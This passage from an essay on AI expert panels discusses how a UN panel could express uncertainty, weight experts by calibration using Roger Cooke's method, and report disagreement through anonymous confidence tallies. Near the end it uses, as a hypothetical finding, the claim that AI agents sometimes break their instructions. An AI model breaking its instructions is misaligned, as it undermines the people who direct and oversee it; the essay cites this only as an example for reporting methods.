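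Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and do not rank them by likelihood. Experts with very different expectations can therefore accept the same text, but officials are left to decide how much money to spend on preparing for each scenario.

The IPCC uses standard terms that are more precise than "plausible". One scale describes probability, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Another describes confidence at five levels, from very low to very high, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is and how far experts agree. An AI panel could use the confidence scale even for questions on which nobody can defend a percentage. It could then distinguish a risk with limited evidence and high agreement from one with plentiful evidence and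 low agreement, a difference that vague wording now can obscure.

Tucker and colleagues recommend terms of this kind for the UN Panel. The terms would make its judgements easier to compare, but authors would still have to negotiate which term to use. If half the authors have high confidence in a finding and half have low confidence, they may settle on "medium" even though none of them has medium confidence.

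### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Structured elicitation, such as the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, replaces open discussion with a fixed procedure for collecting judgements. The survey's anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with eminent colleagues, but its main results give every expert's judgement equal weight.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have been accurate. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), he describes how an analyst first asks the experts test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

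The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, since a very wide range is almost sure to contain the true value but says little about what it is. Experts who do well on both get more weight on the questions the panel is trying to answer, and those with poor calibration may get none.

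A simplified example shows how much this can change. The third group in the earlier table gave estimates of 50, 70 and 90 for a true value of 50. With equal weights, the answer is 70 and the squared error 400. If the test questions give the three people weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer becomes

0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 58

and the squared error falls to 64. If the test questions mislead the analyst and the weights come out in the opposite order, the answer is 82 and the squared error rises to 1,024.

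Scoring panel members on test questions is therefore useful only if their scores predict how well they will answer the real ones. An AI panel could ask its members to forecast the test scores of models due within months, or the number of security incidents that companies will report in the next quarter. Good answers would be a reason to trust someone's forecast of capabilities next year. They would be a much weaker reason to trust that person's judgement about loss of control, which may depend on systems unlike any that exist. A specialist on children, such as Livingstone, would need different test questions from a specialist in cyberattacks.

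The method also works only for questions with a measurable answer. Test scores cannot determine whether a report should open with catastrophe or with harm to children. The method would be politically awkward at the UN as well, where officials might have to explain to a government why its only national on the panel had a weight of zero. A panel could avoid most of these problems by using the method only for a few forecasts and keeping individual scores private.

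### The case for speaking with one voice

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty describes a panel of American geneticists who had to advise in the 1950s on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed about the science but worried that they would lose their authority as experts if they disagreed openly. Beatty argues that such concerns affected how they chose between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting the extent of their disagreement.

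He points out that experts can jointly accept a statement, letting it stand as the group's position whether or not each of them believes it. The UN Panel's disclaimer describes something very similar. The panel is more open than a group that claims to be unanimous, because it admits that members may disagree, but it does not say what they might disagree about.

But panels also have good reasons to report a single view. Officials often need a common starting point, and if a report offers them six positions, they can pick the one that suits a decision they have already made. Companies that oppose regulation could quote a lone dissenter as proof that the science is unsettled. Recorded dissent can also make a minority look larger than it is. Seoighe's notes got their own page, while the views of the nominees who were content with the text got none.

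A joint text also protects its authors. If nobody knows who insisted on a sentence about Meta's models or Russian disinformation, an employer or a government will find it harder to punish that person.

These arguments support keeping names out of a report more than they support hiding the disagreement. The UN Panel could hold a secret ballot on its five or six most important findings and publish the number of members who had high, medium or low confidence in each. If 38 of the 40 members had high confidence that AI agents sometimes break their instructions, a company would find it hard to claim that the panel was evenly divided. If only 22 did, officials would know how many members had doubts before relying on the finding.
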